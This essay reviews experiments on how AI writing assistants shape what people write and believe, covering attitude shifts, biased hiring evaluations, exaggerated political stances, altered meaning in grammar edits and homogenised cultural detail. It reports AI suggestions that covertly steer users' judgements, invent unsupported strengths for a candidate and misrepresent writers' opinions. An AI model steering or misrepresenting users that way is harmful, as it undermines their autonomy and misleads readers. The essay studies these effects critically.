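Invented numbers show how large this problem could be. Suppose that suggestions influence nobody, and that 200 of 1,000 writers have already decided to write about addiction. Because the assistant continues what they type, half of them see a suggestion on the subject, compared with a fifth of the other 800:

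| | Wrote about addiction | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a suggestion about addiction | 100 | 160 |
| Saw no such suggestion | 100 | 640 |

The odds ratio is (100/160) ÷ (100/640) = 4. An assistant with no influence could therefore produce about the same ratio as in the logs. Counting only self-written text doesn't solve the problem, since the writers in this example typed every word themselves. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is "not strictly causal".

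The 2023 experiment provides better evidence because it assigned people to groups at random, so their earlier plans are unlikely to explain differences between the groups. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. However, the comparison covers whole essays, including suggestions that people accepted. Bhat and colleagues also excluded incomplete logs and unusual sessions, which removed about 17% of the people with an assistant but only 9% of the control group, so the groups may no longer have been quite alike.

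### An assistant that changed how people described themselves

Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, tested whether an assistant's suggestions affect the topics people write about. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves as hosts to potential guests on an accommodation site. Each person wrote with one of three assistants, chosen at random. The researchers had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles so that one version tended to suggest hobbies and interests, another work and education, and another hospitality and guests. In tests before the experiment, between 70% and 83% of the sentences each version generated were on its intended topic.

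The table gives the average number of words people wrote about each topic, in texts averaging about 114 words.

| Topic of the text | Interests assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote roughly twice as much about their interests, or about their work, when the assistant favoured that subject. The effect on hospitality was weaker. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the task itself had already led everyone to write about guests, which left little room for an increase.

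Because people were assigned to assistants at random, these differences are much stronger evidence of cause than the correlations in the logs. But the study was small, with 192 people in the final analysis. The two researchers who labelled the topics also knew which assistant each person had used, which could have influenced borderline decisions. Every participant had an assistant, so the results don't show what people would have written about alone.

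Poddar and colleagues also argue that the suggestions influenced people who only read them. They estimated that, among people who accepted no suggested words, those with the interests assistant wrote 9.9 more words about their interests than those with the work assistant. Participants chose how much to accept, which weakens this estimate just as it weakens the claim that attitudes shifted among people who accepted nothing.

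The three assistants took no side on any public question, yet they changed which facts people gave about themselves. When people write about a public question, changing the topics they cover could also change their opinions. One interviewee told Bhat and colleagues that, after a suggestion about the drawbacks of social media, "I started thinking less about the pros."

### Three explanations of the attitude shift

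Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 study of writers' attitudes, told Dolan that her team had not designed its experiments to identify the psychological mechanism. She named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possibilities.

**Cognitive dissonance** is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict. A supporter of the death penalty who has just written that executions are unconstitutional might relieve it by moving her view towards what she wrote. If dissonance explains the shift in writers' views, the shift should be largest among people whose essays contradicted their earlier views, and those people should report discomfort. In the traditional version of the theory, the shift should also depend on whether they wrote freely, because someone acting under orders can blame the orders.

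**Self-perception** requires no discomfort. A person who is unsure what she thinks may infer her attitude from her own behaviour, much as an observer would. She sees that her essay opposes the death penalty and concludes that she must oppose it. The attitude shift should be largest among people with weak or unclear views, and smaller if they attribute the essay to the assistant. It may also depend on how far they feel the text is theirs. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) points out that people sometimes claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is their own.

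In **biased scanning**, the suggestions bring arguments for one side to the writer's mind, and she still recalls them easily when she gives her opinion in the survey. This doesn't require accepting any text, so writers who only read the suggestions should shift their opinions too. The effect should weaken as the writer forgets the arguments, or if something reminds her of the other side just before she answers.

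The attitude shift among people who accepted no suggestions seems to favour biased scanning, but even if that finding is sound, it doesn't rule out the other explanations. If suggestions change what people type themselves, as they appear to in the logs, someone who accepts none can still write a one-sided essay. They could then feel dissonance about the essay or infer their attitude from it.

The failure of warnings is slightly hard to explain by self-perception, because someone who has just learned that the assistant was biased has a reason not to treat the essay as a guide to her own opinion. But she may still treat it as one if, like the people in the interviews, she believes she was in control throughout. Biased scanning explains the failure more easily, since warning someone about an argument doesn't make her forget it.

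### Evidence from essays written without AI

Psychologists studied the effect of writing on attitudes long before AI assistants existed. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a classic type of experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Most participants wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, usually a tuition increase at their university. The experimenters reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about other policies the university should consider.

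Writing in favour of the unpopular policy moved attitudes towards it by 0.31 standard deviations more than writing about other policies did (0.22 to 0.41). The reminder of free choice made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, −0.07 to 0.11), although the traditional version of dissonance theory implies that it should have mattered.

Critics objected that people who didn't receive the reminder still felt moderately free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 among those who did. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that some earlier studies had reported the expected effect despite even higher ratings in their low-choice groups. But they agree that the result doesn't disprove dissonance theory.

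The results on discomfort are also mixed. People who wrote against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception. But the people who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, so discomfort doesn't appear to have driven the change. It could have accompanied a shift caused by self-perception or by spending several minutes thinking of arguments for one side.

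The experiment supports the idea that writing an argument can change the writer's mind, even without an assistant. But its participants knew which side they were supposed to take. Someone with a biased assistant may not notice that she is arguing against her earlier view, and would then feel less of the conflict that causes dissonance.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could test the three explanations together by weakening one at a time. Participants would all write about the same issue, half with an assistant that favours one side and half with one that favours the other. The difference between the two groups' attitudes afterwards would measure the assistants' influence. The researchers would also make three changes to the procedure, each for a random half of the participants.

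| Change | If dissonance is responsible | If self-perception is responsible | If biased scanning is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the survey, writers list arguments for both sides | Little effect | Little effect | Gap shrinks |
| Before writing, they hear that a background noise makes people uneasy | Gap shrinks | Little effect | Little effect |
| Before the survey, they see which parts of the essay came from or followed a suggestion | Gap may shrink | Gap shrinks | Little effect |

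The background noise gives people something else to blame for any discomfort, which Sleegers and colleagues note can prevent the attitude change that dissonance would otherwise cause. Marking the parts of the essay that came from suggestions gives writers a reason not to infer their own views from it, but it could also reduce dissonance by giving them an excuse for having written it. If the marking shrinks the gap and the noise doesn't, self-perception is the more likely explanation. Listing arguments is a less precise test because it might make people reconsider their views regardless of what had changed them.

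The experiment would have to be fairly large. In 2023, the two opposing assistants left people about 0.41 standard deviations apart. With $N$ participants divided equally, the standard error on the difference between two such gaps is about $4/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the gap, the researchers would need

$$N \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 4}{0.205}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}000 \text{ people,}$$

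about twice as many as took part in 2023. The same 3,000 people could test all three changes, because each change would apply to a separately chosen half of them.

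## An experiment in which suggestions changed how people judged a job candidate

Writing assistants can also affect people who never use them, such as job candidates, who don't see the suggestions a manager gets while evaluating them. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested whether suggested phrases about a woman's character would change how evaluators treated her. The phrases changed how evaluators described her and made them less likely to choose her as a colleague. The phrases may also have narrowed the gap between her salary and a male candidate's, but they didn't reliably change which candidate evaluators hired.

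### Jennifer and John

The researchers recruited 672 American adults through Prolific and showed them the résumés of two recent graduates, Jennifer and John, applying for an entry-level financial analyst job. The two had similar grades and test scores, and both had spent two years as research assistants. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory.

While writing, participants could press the tab key to see short phrases suggested by an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them all. The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see neutral phrases ("organized and responsible"), stereotypically female ones ("warm and friendly") or stereotypically male ones ("confident in financial analysis").

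Participants then rated which candidate better fitted various descriptions, on a seven-point scale from John to Jennifer. Their own evaluations stayed on screen as notes. They also chose which candidate to hire, which they would trust to lead a difficult project and which they would enjoy working with more. Finally, they set each candidate's salary between $55,000 and $80,000.

People accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and 39% of the words in their evaluations of her came from the assistant. Compared with neutral phrases, the male phrases raised the share of words about competence by 3 percentage points and lowered the share about warmth by 1.8 points. Few participants seem to have realised what the assistant was doing, and many praised it as helpful.

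### Competence, leadership and pay

The effects on judgements of Jennifer's competence were weaker. Male phrases moved ratings of her technical skills 0.22 points in her favour compared with neutral phrases, which could be chance (p = 0.093). Ratings of her leadership, experience and confidence barely changed. When asked whom they would trust to lead a project, 98 of the about 223 people who had seen male phrases chose Jennifer, compared with 75 in a similar-sized group who had seen female phrases. But male phrases did not reliably lead more people to choose her than neutral phrases did, which is the more relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to replace an ordinary assistant.

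| Outcome | Neutral phrases | Female phrases | Male phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 67% | 71% | 57% |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,132 | $64,174 | $64,446 |
| Average salary for John | $65,116 | $64,845 | $64,802 |
| Salary gap | $984 | $671 | $356 |

The differences in hiring were well within the range of chance. For male versus neutral phrases, the 95% interval runs from roughly a 6-point fall in Jennifer's chances of being hired to a 12-point rise, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

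Liu and colleagues conclude that the male phrases eliminated the salary gap, because the remaining $356 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That doesn't establish that the phrases narrowed it. The test statistics in the paper imply standard errors of about 309 dollars for the gap with neutral phrases and 327 dollars for the gap with male ones, so the estimated narrowing is

$$(984 - 356) \pm 1.96\sqrt{309^2 + 327^2} \approx 628 \pm 882 \text{ dollars.}$$

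The true effect could therefore range from a slight widening of the gap to a narrowing of about $1,500. The gap was also $313 smaller with female phrases than with neutral ones, although female phrases should, if anything, have widened it. A narrowing of $628 is plausible, but a larger replication would need to confirm it.

It is also unclear how much of the original gap was due to prejudice. John's résumé mentioned financial data analysis and a post as treasurer of a student finance club, while Jennifer's mentioned data entry and early trouble with statistics. An unbiased evaluator might have preferred John for an analyst's job. Swapping the names on the résumés for half of the participants would have separated the effect of gender from that of these details.

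### Why Jennifer became less likeable

The male phrases most clearly hurt participants' opinions of Jennifer. About 57% of those who saw male phrases said they would enjoy working with her more than with John, compared with 67% of those who saw neutral phrases. They also rated her as less warm and friendly. Liu and colleagues see signs of gender backlash, in which people penalise women for being assertive or ambitious because they expect women to be caring.

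A simpler explanation is that people may have liked Jennifer less because the assistant had helped them describe her as unfriendly. The researchers had told the assistant to match the tone of each sentence, so when someone began to criticise Jennifer, the "male" version offered criticisms such as "less approachable in group settings" and "sometimes keeps to herself". One participant who hired her wrote that "she may appear to keep to herself". Giving John the same phrases would test this explanation. If he lost as much popularity, backlash against women could not be the cause.

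The instructions could also make the assistant's suggestions inaccurate. In the letter participants read, Jennifer's internship supervisor said that she took longer than some interns to adapt to the pace of work. The assistant's copy, which the researchers had rewritten for the male version, said that she "adapted quickly". One of the sample phrases praised her as "competitive in case competitions", an activity listed on John's résumé but not on hers. The assistant could therefore suggest strengths for which evaluators had seen no evidence, as well as draw attention to strengths they had overlooked.

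### When someone else bears the consequences

In the studies of social media and standardized testing, the assistant changed the opinion of the person using it, who could at least read and reject each suggestion. Jennifer and John could not do this. When the assistant suggested male phrases for Jennifer, the average offer to John was $314 lower than when it suggested neutral phrases for her, although the suggestions about him were the same in every group. The difference may be due to chance. If it was real, it accounts for half of the narrowing of the gap between their offers, and an applicant in John's position would have no way to discover the cause.

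The effects of a decision can also outlast the influence behind it. An evaluator's opinion of Jennifer might return to normal within a week, but her starting salary could affect her pay for years. So evidence that attitude shifts fade is less reassuring in hiring than for a private opinion about fracking.

These decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were not professional recruiters. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might write more carefully, but one who writes dozens of evaluations in an afternoon might accept any suggestion that sounds reasonable.

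### Traits for strangers and characters in stories

Other experiments make it more credible that suggestions can strengthen or weaken gender stereotypes. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with a total of 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked from a short list the traits that best fitted their first impression. They judged 24 faces alone, then another 24 with recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance but presented as coming from an AI.

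Working alone, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Stereotypical recommendations strengthened this tendency, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations and 29% of that in the opposite ones. Allan and colleagues infer that advice influences people less when it challenges a stereotype.

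These percentages don't settle that, because they don't account for participants' original bias. Suppose that bias was 8.5% of the bias in the recommendations, and both kinds of advice moved participants by 37.5%. Their choices would then show 46% of the recommendations' bias in one case (37.5 + 8.5) and 29% in the other (37.5 − 8.5), even though the two kinds of advice were equally powerful. In a later experiment, where GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

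Picking traits is quite different from writing an evaluation. Participants saw only the strangers' faces, so they had no evidence to check the advice against. They also knew that an AI was recommending traits, and never had to put a judgement into their own words.

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to continue short stories on a phone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested single words. Without suggestions, people who specified a new president's gender made the president a man about 15 times as often as a woman. When the keyboard suggested that the president was a woman, the ratio fell to 2.4 to 1. Even with such suggestions, stereotypical characters outnumbered counter-stereotypical ones in every scenario.

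### Whether a good result excuses a hidden method

Suppose a better version of the assistant did remove the effect of prejudice on Jennifer's pay, and an employer installed it without telling the evaluators. The usual defence is the paternalist one that the assistant helps evaluators behave as they would want to. Most evaluators presumably want to be fair, but out of habit they may call a woman "friendly" where they would call a man "analytical". Liu and colleagues compare their assistant to a nudge, a small change in people's surroundings that guides their choices without removing any options, such as making unhealthy food slightly harder to reach in a cafeteria.

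The comparison is imperfect because the main beneficiary is Jennifer, not the evaluator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, an interference is paternalistic only if its sole motive is the good of the person interfered with. A defence based on preventing harm to others is stronger. John Stuart Mill opposed coercing people for their own good but accepted coercion to stop them from harming someone else. Underpaying Jennifer because of her sex harms her, so the evaluator isn't entitled to do it in the way she is entitled to choose an unhealthy lunch.

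*The Moral Permissibility of Perspective-Taking Interventions* (Read and Douglas, 2023) defends some hidden interventions of this kind. In its main example, a mayor brings hostile groups of citizens together, supposedly to decide how to spend city money. Her real aim is to reduce their hostility by getting them to see things from one another's point of view. Read and Douglas argue that this can be permissible, partly because it resembles acceptable deception in research and partly because it draws people's attention to reasons they should consider.

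Their second argument would support a suggestion that reminded an evaluator of Jennifer's research experience, but not praise for competitions that her résumé never mentioned. The comparison with research also fits the experiment better than a product, because an ethics board approved the study by Liu and colleagues and the stakes for participants were low. An employer secretly using the assistant would be deciding real people's pay.

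The main objection is that the assistant still steers the evaluator's judgement without her knowledge. She signs the evaluation, and her employer and the candidates treat it as her own assessment. If the assistant overcorrects or invents a strength, she can't correct for that, because she doesn't know that it favours anyone. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish between being able to resist an influence and knowing about it. Liu and colleagues emphasise that users can reject any suggestion, which lets them resist but doesn't tell them why they might want to.

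One reply is that every assistant has some slant, so its designers might as well choose a fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival out the door to make him late for a job interview. Likewise, an unavoidable slant in an assistant's suggestions doesn't by itself justify adding a secret one.

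Designers would also have to know the direction of the existing bias and how strongly to counteract it. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading AI models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An employer who assumed that every woman needed help could make that imbalance worse. The right strength is hard to set. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest women 52% of the time for 26% of fictional detectives to be women, which is the share among real detectives in the United States. Evaluators and candidates could challenge such choices only if they knew about them.

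### Open alternatives

The paternalist defence depends on the assumption that evaluators would welcome the help, which an employer can check by asking them. Liu and colleagues propose that companies tell managers what the assistant is for and let them opt in, or use it in training sessions and reveal its purpose afterwards. They worry that openness may make the assistant less effective. But in the 2026 study of writers' attitudes, warning people that an assistant was biased did not detectably reduce its influence. If that also holds for hiring, the employer gains little from secrecy, and disclosure alone doesn't give evaluators back full control of their judgement.

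A checklist would leave evaluators more control. The employer could publish the criteria for the job before anyone reads a résumé, then ask evaluators to score both candidates on each one and cite the evidence. The assistant could ask them the same question about Jennifer and John, such as what each has done that shows analytical ability. An evaluator who had thought only about Jennifer's friendliness would have to consider her research, without the software supplying the answer. John would also benefit, because he could ask to see the criteria and challenge a score.

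Open methods have a mixed record. Liu and colleagues cite research in which online diversity training barely changed whom employees hired or promoted, and tools that flag biased wording can miss obvious slurs. Their study didn't compare the assistant with a checklist, which might reduce bias less. But the evidence that hidden suggestions would raise Jennifer's pay is weak, so an employer has little reason to prefer them to a method it could explain to her and John.

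## When assisted text misrepresents its writer

Suppose someone mildly opposes the death penalty and asks an assistant to improve a paragraph in which she says so. Her attitude doesn't change, but the new paragraph makes her sound like a committed campaigner, and she sends it to her local newspaper. An experiment that only surveyed her attitude would find no effect, even though the newspaper's readers would be wrong about how strongly she opposes the death penalty. The risk is greatest with drafting and rewriting, where the assistant produces whole paragraphs.

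### What readers inferred about the writers

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied this with 2,939 writers. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the finished paragraph. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

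Across the research, 11,091 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. The main comparison used the assisted paragraphs as the writers left them and excluded the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, so it covers text that people might really have sent.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Paragraph is informative | +23.4 |
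| Paragraph is clear | +9.5 |
| Paragraph is relevant | +8.7 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing her mind | −0.8 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that the writers were more privileged. The odds ratio was 5.3 for a higher level of education, 4.4 for a higher income and 4.1 for being a native English speaker. If a reader of a writer's own paragraph had a 50% chance of placing her above some level of education, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise that chance to 84% for the assisted version. The odds that readers thought a writer was white rose only slightly, by a factor of 1.1.

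The changes were largest when the model had only the writer's rating to work from, averaging 10.5 points across the 20 impressions that readers scored out of 100. When the model was told to rewrite a finished paragraph, the average change was still 4.8 points, nearly half as large.

These figures compare one text with another, so they don't show which described the writer more accurately. A writer may be more confident in her view than her own hesitant paragraph suggests. Readers might put her confidence at 55 after reading that paragraph and at 65 after reading an assisted version. The second estimate is more accurate if she rates her own confidence at 70, but less accurate if she rates it at 50. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the best evidence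 that the assisted text misrepresented people, because the other results could also mean that it described them better than their own writing did.

Readers acted on what they inferred. In a follow-up study, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer, who would supposedly receive triple the amount and could return some of it. They gave 1.56 pence more to writers of assisted paragraphs. In another study, with 7,996 people, assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' perceptions most, and was not detectable where it had changed them least.

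That pattern doesn't necessarily mean misrepresentation makes text persuasive. The changes were generally larger when the writer's own paragraph was weaker, and the biggest change was in how informative the text seemed. In the pairs with the most change, readers may simply have been comparing a thin argument with a fuller one.

### Why writers preferred the assisted text

The writers disliked some of these changes in principle. They rated their acceptance of AI making their writing clearer at an average of 81 out of 100, compared with only 35 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. They were also generally unhappy about AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background.

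Yet they preferred the assisted paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and edited it in only 23%. Most of the edits were minor. They had already written their own paragraph, so saving effort can't explain the preference. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the assisted text, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

Writers may not have noticed the changes they disliked, or they may have accepted them in exchange for clearer writing. Röttger and colleagues think it unlikely that writers were unaware of the changes, because warning another group about them had no reliable effect on how often that group edited or preferred the assisted text. But each version of the warning reached only about 150 to 190 writers, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The warnings were also general. A writer who learns that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more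 extreme" still has to work out whether it has done so in her own paragraph, and most people have little practice at judging how their writing comes across to strangers.

Some evidence supports a trade-off. Readers who thought a writer was clear and confident also tended to think her opinion was extreme, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.60. Someone who picks the more confident paragraph may therefore get the more extreme one, even if she doesn't want it. When the researchers made the assistant exaggerate less, writers liked its text less.

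### Opinions that disappeared and opinions that hardened

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a chatbot, which participants could use however they liked. About half of the chatbot group used it lightly, for ideas or criticism, and the rest had it generate much of their essay. These heavy users were 69% more likely than the people who wrote alone to produce an essay that a language model classified as neutral.

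Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that the essays failed to convey what their writers thought. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and people with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them. The questionnaires also didn't record participants' own views on the question, so the essays couldn't be checked against them. Heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their essays.

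AI made opinions look more extreme in one study and more neutral in the other, possibly because the assistants were told different amounts about the writer's position. In Röttger's study, the model always received that position, at least as a number. Someone who only pastes in an essay question gives the model no position to argue for, and chatbots often answer contested questions by setting out both sides. An assistant may therefore strengthen a writer's opinion if she states it and weaken it if she doesn't.

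Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested what happens to a stated position, using models alone. They gave a model one of 112 debate topics, such as raising fuel tax, and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words from that stance. A second call to the same model, which saw only the topic and the argument, then had to identify the stance. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each topic and stance, and calculated the average probability that the original stance survived. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, taking the stances in order from strong agreement to strong disagreement, it was

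$$\frac{0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982}{5} = 0.593.$$

None of the nine models tested had an average score above 0.7, and random guessing would score 0.2. GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong opinions but seldom preserved moderate ones. About 82% of the time, a moderate stance became the strong stance on the same side. Asking the model to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and giving it more reasoning effort, raised the score to 0.775.

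Some of this hardening may have come from how the model read the arguments rather than how it wrote them. Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition that people should abandon AI. When the model had written from moderate disagreement, the majority label was never strong disagreement, but the model consistently labelled its own arguments that way. The writing stage failed differently, in that the majority label was disagreement for all 20 arguments meant to agree moderately with the proposition.

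The study covered a single topic, an unusual one for an AI model to write about, and had no human writers. A person arguing for a fuel tax in 100 words might also find it hard to sound only moderately in favour, so it is unclear how much of the loss is specific to AI. Even so, the result is relevant to the letter about the death penalty. If the editor uses an assistant to summarise readers' letters, a mild opinion could harden both when the writer's assistant drafts the letter and when the editor's assistant summarises it.

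### Corrections that changed the meaning

Asking only for a grammar check should be safer. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after an expert's comments. The researchers gave three models the original drafts and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct the grammar reversed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, although the new premise supports the opposite one, and removed "perhaps". No grammatical error in the student's sentence required either change. Someone skimming the result could easily miss the reversal because nearly all of the original words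 are still there.

It is less clear how common such reversals are. The researchers used embeddings to estimate how much each essay's meaning had changed. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. With only an instruction to fix grammar, the models changed the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one such measure. When the models also received the expert's comments, one changed the essays by 0.033 and another by 0.042. The main analyses included those comments, many of which were about claims and evidence, so the models had conflicting instructions. Much of the change in these "grammar" edits may have come from trying to follow the expert's advice.

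The changes were far larger for what the paper calls minimal edits, but those edits came from a prompt to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which few people would expect to produce small changes. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's headline: an assistant that is only correcting grammar usually changes little, but it can occasionally reverse a sentence's meaning, and the writer has no reason to check for that.

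### Signs of who is writing

Readers can learn less about a writer from an edited text even when its argument is unchanged. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025), three older models polished thousands of texts written by people. The rewrites mostly kept the content, with 87% of the embedding scores showing at least 95% similarity to the original. But variation in the writing's complexity fell, typically by 21% to 50%.

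High similarity is good evidence that a polished text kept its subject, but much weaker evidence that it kept its position. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and its opposite share almost every word, and embeddings can place them close together, so this result is compatible with the reversed sentence about self-driving cars. Embeddings can also register a change of style as a change of content. Neither study measured how often a polished text contradicts its writer.

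Sourati and colleagues also trained software to predict writers' characteristics from their original texts, then applied it to the polished versions. Its accuracy score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 expected by chance. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected by chance. The software more often mistook the writers for older people, men and Democrats. However, it was trained only on unassisted text, so software trained on polished text might still detect clues that it missed. Human readers are in a similar position if they learned to judge people from writing before AI assistants were common.

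Someone applying for a job may be glad to lose these clues if they would let an employer guess her age. The loss is less welcome when a person is trying to describe her own life. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and emailed a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. About half saw short completions from GPT-4o as they typed. Nobody had instructed the model to favour either culture, but its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

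The completions made up about half of the text that Indian participants submitted. One participant writing about Diwali without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used them, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any festival. Participants who wrote about biryani without AI gave regional recipes and side dishes, while those with AI were more likely to mention its rich flavours. Nothing in the assisted descriptions was false, but a reader would learn little from them about how the writer celebrates or cooks.

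The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Most of the increase came from Indian writers moving towards the Americans' normal style. Software that guessed a writer's country was right for 83% of the unassisted emails and 60% of the assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the software had lost most of its ability to tell the groups apart. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

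The sample was small, and the statistical tests make the similarity result look more certain than it is because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote them all. It is also unclear whether the completions led people to name things they didn't prefer. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

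### Petitions on Change.org

The petition website Change.org provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2023, it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares how petitions changed in the two sets of countries. This separates the tool's effect from trends common to all four countries, provided that their petitions would have kept changing in parallel without the tool.

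Access to the tool added about 55 words to the typical petition, previously 110 words long, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 9% more similar to one another. In titles, "stop" and "let" became less common, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common. People who rated a sample of petitions thought those written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive.

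Once writers had access to the tool, the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74), from roughly 28%. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that writers with access used the tool for over half of their petitions. If it affected only the petitions written with it, the share of those reaching ten signatures fell by up to about 9 points.

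Corpus and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The drafts may lack the local detail that makes a cause convincing, and the titles did become less specific. Readers may distrust text that sounds like AI. Or writers may feel that the petition is less their own and so share it less with friends, who provide many of a typical petition's signatures. Only the first is a case of text misrepresenting its writer, by making someone with a particular grievance sound like everyone else. Corpus and colleagues can't tell which reason is correct, and they didn't ask writers whether their petitions said what they meant. But the study does show that a text can score higher for quality without serving its writer's purpose any better. Change.org has nevertheless made the tool more prominent, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could no longer choose to start without it.

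### Approving a text and being represented by it

A government minister is answerable for every line of a speech she delivers, even if an aide wrote it, and few people would say the speech misrepresents her just because she didn't draft it. Writers who read an assistant's paragraph, could have edited it and chose it over their own seem to be in the same position. On this view, the assisted text is theirs, and anyone who calls it a distortion is treating a writer's first attempt as more authentic than her considered choice.

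A first draft doesn't necessarily express its writer's opinion accurately, particularly when the writer struggles with writing or is working in a second language. People know their own opinions better than researchers do, and in the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers said that the assisted paragraph reflected their opinion better in 1,477 of 4,503 cases, or about a third.

But a writer's approval mainly settles who is responsible for a text. An approved text can still mislead readers about the writer, just as someone can choose a flattering dating profile photograph that doesn't look like them. In the other two-thirds of cases, writers either didn't prefer the assisted text or preferred it for some other reason.

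A writer who thinks a paragraph reflects her opinion can be wrong about what it conveys. She can check whether she agrees with each sentence, as the writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues did, but readers also draw conclusions from emphasis, tone and what the text leaves out. Someone who opposes the death penalty because courts convict innocent people may also agree that it violates the Eighth Amendment. If the assisted paragraph discusses only the amendment, she can agree with every sentence, and readers will still be mistaken about her reasons.

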